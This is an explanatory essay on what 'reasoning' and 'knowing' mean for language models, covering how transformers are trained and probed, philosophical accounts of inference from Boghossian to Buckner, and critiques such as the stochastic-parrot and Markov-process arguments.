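# What "reasoning" and "knowing the truth" mean when said of language models

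## What is a language model, and what evidence do we have about one?

A language model is a neural network trained to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and informed people describe these models in incompatible ways. Their makers sell the leading ones as "reasoning models", and in May 2026 one of OpenAI's solved a famous open problem in mathematics, as John Pavlus recounts in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues for the claim in its title, while *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) holds that the standard definitions of reasoning do not fit what these networks compute. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes text generation as "stochastic path completion",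 a partly random walk along learned links between words, and contrasts it with the way an agent forms judgements.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that authors in different disciplines use "reasoning" and "understanding" in different senses and bring unstated assumptions about which evidence counts. Two people can therefore accept every measurement of a system and still describe it in opposite terms. Pavlus roughly defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. A model's written output can meet that description, but a philosopher who thinks that only a believer can reason will also require the model to have beliefs. The rest of the disagreement is about facts, which depend on how the systems work and how researchers test them.

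### Tokens, layers and activations

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, and a language model receives these tokens rather than letters. "Strawberry", for example, may become "str", "aw" and "berry" (*Deflating Deflationism*, 2025). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports that after "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" was 0.51 and that of "are" was 0.06, which leaves 0.43 for all other tokens. To produce a longer text, a program picks one of the more probable tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

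The dominant design for these networks is the transformer. Each token enters it as an embedding, a list of numbers that at first depends on that token alone. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds a weighted mixture of information from other tokens (in chatbots, only earlier ones) to each token's list, and a small network then transforms the result. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the list for "it" take up information from "class". After the last layer, the list at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. Transformers vary widely in size. GPT-2 Small, from 2019, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, while Qwen2.5, the larger of the models Schiffman examined, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token.

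A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, and they exist only during that processing. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) distinguishes them from the weights, the long-lasting parameters that training adjusts and that stay the same from one text to the next. Researchers who ask what a model represents at a given moment generally look at its activations.

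### Training

The first stage, pretraining, trains the model to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate it with the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, cut off after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own". An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word, "way", and adjusts the weights slightly to make "way" more probable there. Repeating this over a large collection of text, often trillions of words, produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

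Developers turn the base model into a product through post-training. They first train it further on example questions with good answers. They then collect human rankings of its responses, train a second network to predict those rankings, and use that network's scores as rewards, which makes highly ranked kinds of response more likely. Some problems don't need a human judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a computer can often check the outcome of a reasoning task automatically, so developers can reward the model directly for correct results. "Trained to predict text" therefore accurately describes only the stage before post-training. Whether even that stage rules out reasoning is a separate question.

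Training on checkable problems produced the systems now sold as reasoning models. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) traces them to a 2021 finding that models did better at multi-step calculations when told to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". The technique got its present name, chain of thought, from larger-scale work in 2022. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to write this way without being asked, and DeepSeek-R1 followed in 2025. The idea is that intermediate text is useful if it makes the correct answer more probable than if the model had answered at once.

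Writing out intermediate steps might help a language model solve a problem because of the model's architecture. One pass through the layers allows only a limited number of successive operations, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical results showing that transformers cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. Each token the model writes becomes input to another pass, which allows further operations. However, the written steps may not be the ones that produce the answer.

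Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds to a model's abilities. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, survey experiments that give a model many attempts at each problem and count a success if any attempt is right. The reasoning model does better than its base model on a single attempt, but the base model catches up over many attempts. This suggests that the rewards used in post-training made an existing ability more dependable rather than creating a new one. Other experiments found solutions after training that the base model had not produced. Hu and colleagues report that these findings may both hold if rewards extend a model's range only where earlier training has supplied the component skills. Either way, a base model's usual answer may be a poor guide to what it can do.

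### Behavioural evidence

Researchers learn about a trained model by testing what it does and by examining the processes inside it. Both methods are easiest to see in a case where nobody disputes the right answer, such as a question of English grammar.

*Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), a study by Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg of an older type of network, uses the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The verb has to agree with "keys", but the closest noun is "cabinet", so a network that matched verbs to the nearest noun would give "is" a higher probability than "are". The experimenter feeds in "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the two probabilities, without asking the model any question about grammar.

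One correct preference is weak evidence, so the experimenter varies the nouns, the verb, the number of each noun and the distance between subject and verb. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), models generally choose the correct verb form, even across nested clauses, but their accuracy falls as the distance grows and depends on the particular words. With infrequent verbs, models that fill in a missing word lean towards whichever form was more common in training. This pattern looks like sensitivity to sentence structure mixed with sensitivity to word frequency. A more demanding test also controls the training text. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences where the subject and verb are adjacent. These models still chose the right verb in new sentences with many words in between, which memory of similar sentences cannot easily explain.

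### Mechanistic evidence

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied one to BERT, a model that fills in a masked word anywhere in a sentence. They recorded the 768 activations at a given word, r, and trained the probe to compute

P(singular | r) = σ(θ · r + b),

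where θ assigns a weight to each activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. For nouns, the probe removed nearly all uncertainty about singular or plural at every layer. At the position of a masked verb it found nothing in the input, and nearly everything by the middle layers. Information about the subject had evidently reached the place where the model needed it.

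That shows only that the information is present. A probe may pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's output, and a complicated probe may compute the property itself. To find out whether BERT used the information, Lasri and colleagues deleted the direction the probe relied on from the activations, trained a new probe, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no probe of this kind could recover grammatical number. BERT's accuracy at agreement dropped. There was no similar drop when they deleted directions learned from verbs at the noun instead, so the drop was not just the effect of damaging the network.

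A sharper experiment is to replace the information with its opposite and check whether the model makes a specific, predicted mistake. In each of six models, Schiffman found a single axis in the activations that tracked singular against plural, and reversed the activations along it. After "The key next to the cabinets", the probability of "is" fell from 0.51 to 0.01 and that of "are" rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Across the test sentences, Schiffman scored how reliably the models preferred plural verbs more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones, with 0.5 as chance. The six models scored between 0.81 and 0.93 normally and below 0.10 after the reversal. Making the same change while a model was writing produced "all men is created equal". Interventions can also correct mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) recounts an experiment on an older network in which researchers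 took sentences that the model got wrong and improved its accuracy by nudging the activations towards the correct grammatical number.

These methods have weaknesses. An intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary text would produce. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because a network may carry the same information in several places. When Schiffman tested a harder task, predicting "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", removing the relevant activations at the final word left the behaviour largely intact. Removing them both there and at the repeated name pushed performance towards chance. Grammatical number is also relatively easy to test, because it has two values and an obvious expected effect on the verb. It is much less clear what an experimenter should look for, or how the output should change, when testing for the truth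 of a statement or the validity of an argument.

### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, how well someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf define both terms so that they apply to machines without assuming that machines have knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student who lacks the ability passes by cheating or a student who has it panics and fails.

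Correct answers on a test don't prove that a model has the ability being tested, because it may have used a shortcut. For example, a network that matched every verb to the nearest noun would correctly complete "The key to the cabinet" with "is". Its mistake would show only when the nouns differed in number, as in "The key to the cabinets". The test questions, or similar ones, may also have been in the model's training text. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), gives the same warning using the example of a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic.

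Failures can be just as misleading. A model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" receives tokens and has no direct access to letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor thinking. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which researchers showed models the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked them to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which was better. The researchers also compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. This comparison often gave better results, which means that some models had the grammatical information but still answered the question incorrectly. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes on such grounds that a model's competence lies in its probabilities and its performance in its prompted answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)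 extends the point to psychology, arguing that a base model's probabilities may still show that it understands others' false beliefs when it cannot answer a test of this ability in the required format.

*Deflating Deflationism* reasonably holds that a failure shows a lack of ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having the ability. Someone determined to defend a model could still blame every failure on some obstacle, but researchers can often remove the supposed obstacle and test the model again. For example, an early comparison found that people handled agreement in deeply nested sentences better than models did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen later put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. If the models had still failed, the case against them would have been stronger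 than before.

### Three questions

Suppose a model answers that 17 times 24 is 408. Whether it reasoned depends on whether it worked out the product or reproduced a familiar string. Whether it believes the answer depends on what state it is in, and on whether any such state amounts to taking something to be true. Whether it knows the answer also depends on how that state is connected to the fact, since a lucky guess is correct but isn't knowledge. These questions can have different answers, as they do for people, who reason from assumptions they reject in order to refute them, and hold beliefs they never inferred, some of which are false.

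Writers on language models often don't separate these questions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an exchange in which Yildirim and Paul credited models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions. Goddu and colleagues replied that models know nothing in the human sense, and also denied that they have genuine belief or understanding. The questions are related, since on some accounts reasoning is a transition between beliefs, and on many accounts knowledge requires belief. If those accounts are right, a system without beliefs could neither reason nor know anything, but the accounts themselves need to be defended.

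Whether a model is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be one, is separate from these three questions. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious, but leave open whether the models reason. Goldstein and Levinstein also investigate beliefs and desires without first settling consciousness, though they acknowledge theories on which mental representation depends on conscious experience. On such theories, a model without experience has no beliefs. That conclusion does not follow from the naturalistic theories Goldstein and Levinstein mainly use, which explain representation through physical processes.

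## What do philosophers and cognitive scientists mean by reasoning?

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, use the example of someone looking for her keys. She thinks that they are in her bag or her jacket, and that they are not in her jacket, so she concludes that they are in her bag. Her argument is valid because of its form, "A or B; not B; therefore A", which logicians call disjunctive syllogism. An argument is only a set of statements, whereas reasoning, or inference, is something that happens in a thinker. A chatbot will readily complete the argument about the keys, but whether it has inferred anything depends on what inferring requires, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

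### The taking condition

The most demanding account comes from Paul Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with cases in which one belief causes another without any inference. In an example he takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man sees a woman called Aline, drops his coffee because he has seen her, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other. Boghossian's second case shows that a more direct causal link isn't enough for inference either. Whenever a habitually depressed man thinks that he is having fun, he goes on to think that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. He isn't inferring this, since he doesn't regard his enjoyment as evidence of suffering.

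Boghossian takes the missing element from a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege, who described inferring as making a judgement "because we are cognisant of other truths as providing a justification for it". He loosens this description because people also infer from false beliefs and draw conclusions that their premises do not support. Under the resulting "taking condition", a thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it for that reason. The woman looking for her keys must take her beliefs about the bag and the jacket to show where the keys are, though she need not spell this out to herself. Boghossian compares quick, everyday inference to using a familiar phone, where rules that a person once followed deliberately still guide her while she thinks about other things.

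He defends the condition partly by pointing to what it explains. A mathematician is troubled to learn that her premises do not guarantee her conclusion, while a scientist often is not. This makes sense if the mathematician thought her premises guaranteed her conclusion and the scientist thought his only made his conclusion likely. The condition would also explain why nobody seems able to infer Fermat's Last Theorem, which took centuries to prove, directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, since ordinary people cannot see that the axioms support the theorem without going through a proof.

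People criticise one another for bad reasoning, but not for seeing a visual illusion or for the associations that come to mind. Boghossian's main argument in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019) is that this difference makes sense only if reasoning is something a person does. He imagines a creature wired to go straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's theorem. The creature ends up with a true belief, but it has no view about whether the axioms support the theorem, so in Boghossian's sense it has not reasoned. On this account, a correct answer is very little evidence of reasoning, however difficult the problem.

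### Carroll's regress

The taking condition faces a problem that Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, raised in 1895. In the dialogue told by Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle and challenges Achilles to make him accept the conclusion. The same thing can happen with the keys:

1. The keys are in the bag or the jacket.
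2. The keys are not in the jacket.
3. If 1 and 2 are true, the keys are in the bag.

If someone accepts 1 and 2 but won't conclude anything until she also accepts 3, which says that they support the conclusion, then by the same standard she must accept a fourth statement, that if 1, 2 and 3 are true then the keys are in the bag. She must then accept a fifth, and so on. In Carroll's story, Achilles has filled most of a notebook after some months, and the Tortoise has still not reached the conclusion. If taking premises to support a conclusion means adding another premise, no one can finish an inference.

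Boghossian agrees that taking cannot be another premise. It might be a background belief, but then he has to say how a background belief differs from a premise. He cannot say that the thinker bases her conclusion only on the premise, because basing is what he is trying to explain. A more promising idea is that the thinker follows a rule, such as "from 'A or B' and 'not B', conclude A", since someone who follows a rule treats her circumstances as a reason. On the most natural picture of rule-following, though, she has to know what the rule says, notice that it applies and conclude that she should do what it requires. That is itself an inference, so the regress starts again. Following a rule also cannot be just a disposition to think in the right pattern, because the rule should explain why she has the disposition. In 2012 Boghossian concluded that following a rule is a basic capacity that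 cannot be analysed into simpler parts. He added that reasoning might then be as hard as consciousness to fit into a scientific view of the world.

Boghossian later became more optimistic. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he proposes that it strikes the thinker as obvious that the premises support the conclusion. Like a perception, this intuition does not need support from an inference. To explain how the intuition leads the thinker to draw the conclusion without a further inference, he gives the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, and who acts on that intention without stopping to infer anything.

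The tennis player may not be an example of a mental state guiding action without inference. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies points out that the player hits a backhand only because he also believes that the ball is coming to his left. The player combines this belief with an intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, which has the form of an inference, even if he makes it too fast to notice. Smithies grants that a mental state might guide inference without further inference, but thinks that nobody has yet given a plausible example.

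In response to these difficulties, Wright (2012) abandons the taking condition. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, keeps it but abandons rules, arguing that a person reasoning about her keys is thinking about the keys, not about which beliefs a rule permits. Valaris describes reasoning as ruling out ways the world might be. Once the person has ruled out the possibilities in which the keys are in the jacket, only those in which they are in the bag remain.

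It is hard to say what evidence could show that a language model meets the taking condition. The model would need beliefs, and whether it has any is a separate dispute. It would also have to take its premises to support its conclusion, and its explanations cannot establish that it does. If asked, a chatbot will say that it chose the bag because the premises ruled out every other place. Boghossian rejects the parallel suggestion that a person's reasons are whatever she would cite if asked. What she cites may be very good evidence of her reason, but citing it does not make it her reason.

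Looking inside the model doesn't obviously help either. Suppose researchers found activations that represented the premises as supporting the conclusion, and showed by intervention that the conclusion depended on those activations. Boghossian could reply that this is only machinery, as he says of processes in the human brain that nobody consciously controls. In the 2018 paper he excludes machines because people hold the designers, builders or users responsible for what the machines do. This reason is fairly weak by itself, because it describes how people treat machines at present and leaves open what a machine would have to be like to deserve different treatment.

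### Inferential knowledge without taking

Smithies's main objection is that the taking condition would deny people knowledge that they plainly have. Suppose you have planned a bike ride with a friend and hear that it will rain. You go to bed wondering whether your friend will cancel, and wake up knowing that she will. You did not consciously go through any premises, but your knowledge depends on what you already knew about the weather and your friend. Boghossian would say that your earlier experience caused an intuition. But if you had only been guessing about your friend's habits, you would not now know that the ride was off. Inference from what you knew explains why, and a merely causal story does not.

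Smithies makes a similar point about a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!", and a dog that fetches its ball when it knows who is at the door. It is hard to see how they could know who has arrived except by inference, yet neither is likely to have a concept of one thing supporting another. Boghossian conjectures that children acquire such a concept at about three or four, so many children would count as reasoners but toddlers would not. He excludes animals because he doubts that they have enough control over their thinking. Smithies replies that animals and toddlers act for reasons even though nobody holds them responsible for their actions, so a lack of responsibility should not prevent them from believing things for reasons either.

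The condition may also fail to separate inference from association, which it was introduced to do. Suppose the depressed man does take his own fun to show that the world is full of suffering, but this thought only triggers the belief by association. He then believes the conclusion because he takes the premise to support it, but he has not inferred it. An inferred belief has to come about in the right way, and Boghossian admits that his condition does not specify what that way is. Smithies offers no analysis of inference either, and suspects that there may be none, so I see no reason to count this against Smithies alone.

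McHugh and Way also reject the condition, but they replace it with the weaker claim that a person who draws a conclusion treats her premises as if they supported it, and commits herself to their doing so. For example, it would be irrational to conclude from a horoscope that you will pass a test while believing that horoscopes are no guide to test results. The weaker claim explains much of the appeal of Frege's remark without requiring the woman with the keys to have any thought about whether her premises support her conclusion.

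Even without the taking condition, language models do not automatically count as reasoning. Smithies still requires the premises and conclusion to be states of the thinker as a whole, and suggests that this may mean they are accessible to consciousness. Mechanistic experiments could show that a model's answer about the bag depends on internal states that carry the two premises, but not that those states belong to the model as a whole in Smithies's sense.

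### Brandom's social account

The American philosopher Robert Brandom also connects reasoning with responsibility, but he sees reasoning as a public practice rather than a private mental act. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he treats an assertion as a commitment that other people may ask the speaker to justify. She is entitled to the commitment if she can give adequate reasons for it, or if nobody has good grounds to challenge it. For Brandom, reasoning consists of inferring some commitments from others and justifying them when asked.

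If a woman says that her keys are in her bag or her jacket, and that they are not in the jacket, she has committed herself to their being in the bag, whether or not she has noticed. She can cite those two statements if anyone asks why the keys should be there. If her brother then reminds her that she also uses a drawer, she is no longer entitled to say that the keys are in the bag or the jacket, so she is no longer entitled to the conclusion. Brandom compares the way people keep track of these changes to keeping score in a game.

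He contrasts a speaker with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may identify red things as reliably as any person, but its squawk does not commit it to the claim that the thing is coloured or rule out the claim that it is green. On this account, animals without language do not reason in the full sense, and people's unconscious processes matter mainly because they lead to claims that the person can then defend or withdraw.

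Researchers could test much of this by talking with a language model. They could mention the drawer and see whether the model withdraws its conclusion, then raise an irrelevant objection and see whether it keeps the conclusion. A model that backed down both times would be responding to pressure rather than reasons. Passing the test would not show that the model had undertaken a commitment, because that involves being answerable for it. Whether a chatbot can be answerable depends partly on which norms people ought to apply to it, and neither behavioural nor mechanistic evidence settles that.

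### Bare inferential transitions

Cognitive scientists often want an account of inference that helps explain behaviour, not one that settles who deserves blame for reasoning badly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, base their account on the difference between inference and association. If a person associates two thoughts, good evidence that they are unrelated will not break the link, which weakens only when she repeatedly encounters one without the other. An inference responds directly to evidence, so someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana.

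What some philosophers call a bare inferential transition has two main requirements. First, the thoughts must be structured like sentences, with definite parts in a definite arrangement. A picture lacks this structure, since you can cut a picture of a banana anywhere and each piece will still show some of the scene. Second, the system must have a logical rule built into its architecture, so that thoughts with one structure lead to a thought with another unless something interferes. A logical rule depends on the arrangement of the parts and on terms such as "or" and "not", whatever the thoughts are about. A system that always went from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" would be following a non-logical rule, because the rule applies only to thoughts about rain and streets.

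In the keys example, the woman's mind would move from "bag or jacket" and "not jacket" to "bag", and the same rule would take her from "soup or salad" and "not salad" to "soup". She does not have to notice or approve of the step. This also gives Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum an answer to Carroll. The Tortoise can keep asking for another premise because Achilles keeps writing the rule down as something to accept. A thinker can use a built-in rule without first accepting it as a statement, so no regress begins.

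They cite evidence that people make such transitions unconsciously. In one experiment, people saw a sentence like "If p then q" for two and a half seconds, and then p for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that they didn't notice it. This made q easier to process. When the experimenters flashed q instead, p did not become easier to process. Simple association between p and q would predict an effect in both directions, while the logical rule only allows inferring q from p. The experiment tested "if" and not "or", so it doesn't show that people have the rule for the keys built in, but it makes unconscious rule-governed inference credible.

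Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also allow for something like Boghossian's taking. They imagine a logician who has come to believe that arguments of the form "if p then q; p; therefore q" are invalid, but whose mind still makes the transition from the premises to the conclusion. Unlike most people, she would not be disposed to endorse that transition by thinking "p, therefore q". They call an inference that the thinker is disposed to endorse a "rich inferential transition", and it too may be unconscious.

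To settle whether a language model reasons in this sense, researchers would need to examine its mechanisms and find out whether its internal states have sentence-like parts and whether a single logical rule connects those states across cases. Neither correct answers nor mistakes would be enough, because performance can differ from competence in models too. A rule that the model had learned could apparently count as part of its architecture, because Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum define a built-in rule by how the system would behave without interference. Engineers, by contrast, use "architecture" for a network's design before training.

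### General procedures and the lower bound

The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a broader distinction, which Millière and Buckner apply to language models, between content-specific and non-content-specific computations. A content-specific computation works only for particular contents, as when a model has learned to put "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", while a non-content-specific computation applies the same procedure to any contents. A model might complete the argument about the keys with a content-specific computation if "in my bag" often followed "not in my jacket" in its training text. If it used a general procedure, it should do equally well with invented objects and places, and with the bag and jacket swapped.

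A procedure can be general without being logical. Suppose a model always named the place that the second premise didn't mention. Given "The keys are in the bag or the jacket" and "The keys are not in the jacket", it would correctly answer "the bag". The same procedure would work for any other pair of places, so the computation would not be content-specific. But if the second premise were "The keys are in the jacket", the model would still answer "the bag", because its answer doesn't depend on whether the premise contains "not". Shea's distinction therefore rules out memorised phrases but not this shortcut, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account rules out both.

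Behavioural tests with unfamiliar words and altered premises are easy to run and can expose both kinds of failure. But they cannot cover every case, and a model with enough special-purpose habits might pass them. Mechanistic evidence could go further by showing that the same internal steps handle keys, soup and invented objects, and that replacing the activations for "jacket" with those for "bag" changes the answer to match. Researchers have found circuits of roughly this kind in some trained networks.

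Cameron Buckner sets the least demanding standard, a "lower bound" for inference that is meant to include flexible thinking in animals. The thinker may judge a new situation by its similarity to others, using something like a mental map and rules of thumb that suit its surroundings. It does not need sentence-like representations or strictly logical rules. A dog that finds one of two hiding places empty and goes straight to the other might be reasoning in this sense, even if nothing in its head corresponds to "or". To meet this standard, a language model would need general procedures that respond to the structure of its internal representations, not just stored pairs of inputs and outputs. Success in varied new situations would be some evidence of such procedures, and interventions could show whether the model relied on them.

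| Account | Does unconscious human inference count? | Do animals reason? | What evidence bears on a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | Not if the person is unaware of the premises | No | Neither kind is enough |
| Smithies | Yes, if the states belong to the person | Very probably | Mechanistic for the causal link; neither kind for whose states they are |
| Brandom | Only through claims the person can answer for | Not without language | Behavioural, together with norms of responsibility |
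| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Yes, if it follows a logical rule | Only those with sentence-like thoughts | Mainly mechanistic |
| Shea's distinction | Yes, if general procedures count as reasoning | Possibly, on the same condition | Both kinds |
| Buckner | Yes | Yes, when their thinking is flexible enough | Both kinds |

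## Does being trained to predict text rule out reasoning?

Under most accounts of reasoning, we need evidence to tell whether a language model reasons. Some critics think the models' training already settles the question. They argue that a language model is a statistical predictor of text, and that a statistical predictor cannot reason, however well it performs. If they are right, even a model that proved a new theorem would not have reasoned, and no experiment could show otherwise.

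### Stochastic parrots

The best-known slogan for this view, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues mainly criticised the race to build ever larger language models. They described such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning". They argued that readers find sense in the output because people are used to text written to communicate. The model, on their account, has no such intention and no picture of the world or its reader, since its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Bender and Alexander Koller had defended a similar claim about meaning in 2020, with a thought experiment about an octopus. In a later commentary, *Stochastic Parrots*, Bender explains that the phrase was meant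 to make vivid what language models do when people use them to produce text, and denies ever having said "AI is a stochastic parrot".

Whether a system uses words meaningfully does not by itself settle whether it predicts text or can reason. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) points out that real parrots copy sounds without predicting anything, while a system that predicts words might in principle also use them meaningfully. It is also not obvious that reasoning requires meaning. A program can derive "A" from "A or B" and "not B" without any information about what the letters stand for. Someone who thinks that reasoning must be about something will deny that the program reasons, but this objection does not depend on whether the program predicts text.

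### Language models as Markov processes

The computer scientist Bertram Højer makes an argument that is directly about reasoning. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, he starts from the common definition of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues in five steps that language models do something else:

1. A model has a finite vocabulary, V, and can take in at most L tokens at once. This stretch of text is its context, and there are finitely many possible contexts.
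2. The context fixes the probabilities of the next token. In a Markov process, what happens next depends only on the present state and not on how the process got there. If the state is the current context, a language model is a Markov process.
3. The rule that assigns a probability distribution to each state is a Markov kernel, written κ(· | x) for a context x.
4. Training adjusts the kernel to match the training text. It does not require the kernel to treat logically equivalent contexts alike, or to give conclusions that follow from the premises.
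5. When the output looks logical, the kernel is therefore reproducing regularities in the text. Højer calls these regularities approximate invariances, and concludes that the model matches patterns and does not reason.

He defines two kinds of invariance. Let T be a group of changes to a prompt that preserve its logic, such as putting the premises in a different order. A model has approximate transformation invariance if, for every change t in T,

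TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε_T.

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Suppose a prompt states that the keys are in the bag or the jacket, then that they are not in the jacket, and stops at "So they are in the". A model gives "bag" a probability of 0.9 and "jacket" 0.1. With the premises swapped, it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is

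½ (|0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4|) = 0.3,

so ε_T must be at least 0.3 for this model. A program that always picks the more probable token will answer "bag" both times and hide the difference. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it will answer "jacket" one time in ten with the first wording and four times in ten with the second.

Inferential invariance concerns a particular rule of logic, r. Whenever the rule leads from premises x to a conclusion y, the model should satisfy

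κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ_r.

In the example the correct answer has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, so δ_r is at least 0.4.

Neither measure is a test of reasoning by itself. A model that gave the same probabilities after every prompt would have perfect transformation invariance, even though it ignored the premises. Inferential invariance would detect that problem, but it would also penalise a model for dividing its probability between "bag" and "handbag". Højer accepts that the measures show only how stable the kernel is. He suggests replacing the word "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample. This could cause new confusion, since many philosophers use the two words for the same thing.

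### What the Markov description leaves open

A theorem prover is a program that derives conclusions by applying explicit rules of logic. The computer running it has a finite memory, and the contents of that memory at one moment determine the contents at the next. The computer is therefore a Markov process too, with probabilities that are all 0 or 1 unless the program chooses at random which rule to try. So a system can be a Markov process and still follow logical rules.

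The Markov description also leaves out how the network computes probabilities from a context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible full contexts. No network could store separate probabilities for each, so it must use a more compact procedure. That procedure might be a huge collection of shortcuts, or it might include a general way of handling "or" and "not".

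Højer's point about guarantees is harder to dismiss, because nothing in training ensures that a model will be consistent. But people aren't guaranteed to be consistent either, so if reasoning required that guarantee, people would not reason. Højer takes the idea of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people violate it. In one of their experiments, 72% of participants chose a health programme that would save 200 of 600 people for certain. Only 22% of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die. By Højer's formula, the two sets of choices are 0.5 apart. Millière and Buckner note that people also accept an invalid argument more easily when they believe its conclusion.

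Højer's best reply would be that the source of the consistency matters. A theorem prover is consistent because it has a rule that applies to any content, and a person who makes a logical mistake can often come to see it as one. A language model, he could say, is consistent only where its training text happened to make it so. This is a much better argument, but it depends on what the model has learned. Children learn to multiply partly from examples and can still end up with a general method. If a network learned a general rule from regularities in text, its answers would still come from that rule. Højer writes that nobody knows whether language models can enforce logical structure in principle. He plans to investigate by training small transformers on artificial data whose logic he controls.

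### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call a mistake often made in such arguments the "redescription fallacy". Someone describes a system in simple, unflattering terms and concludes that it cannot have a sophisticated ability. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is a collection of firing neurons. To make the argument valid, a critic would have to show that such a system cannot carry out the relevant process.

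In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner find two errors in the claim that language models only predict tokens. The claim leaves out post-training, and it assumes that a system's training objective fully describes what the system does.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare post-training to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40, by contrast, was designed to displace water, and although many people use it as a lubricant, the company has hardly changed the formula to suit them. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers modify them to answer questions and give advice. This is a good reason to stop calling them "just" predictors, but it is not evidence that they reason, because optimising a product for a purpose does not determine how it achieves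 that purpose.

A comparison with natural selection shows the other error. Evolution favoured whatever helped organisms survive and reproduce, and it produced an animal that can do algebra, but we don't conclude that a person solving an equation is only reproducing. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the overemphasis on prediction as a confusion of levels, since human brains, at one level, also predict their next sensory input. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this overemphasis to some biologists' view that selection acts only on genes. That view left out the organisation of genomes and organisms, which biologists needed to explain how evolution works. Similarly, to explain why one model is good at questions about baseball and another at questions about baking, we need to know what each has learned, not just that both predict tokens.

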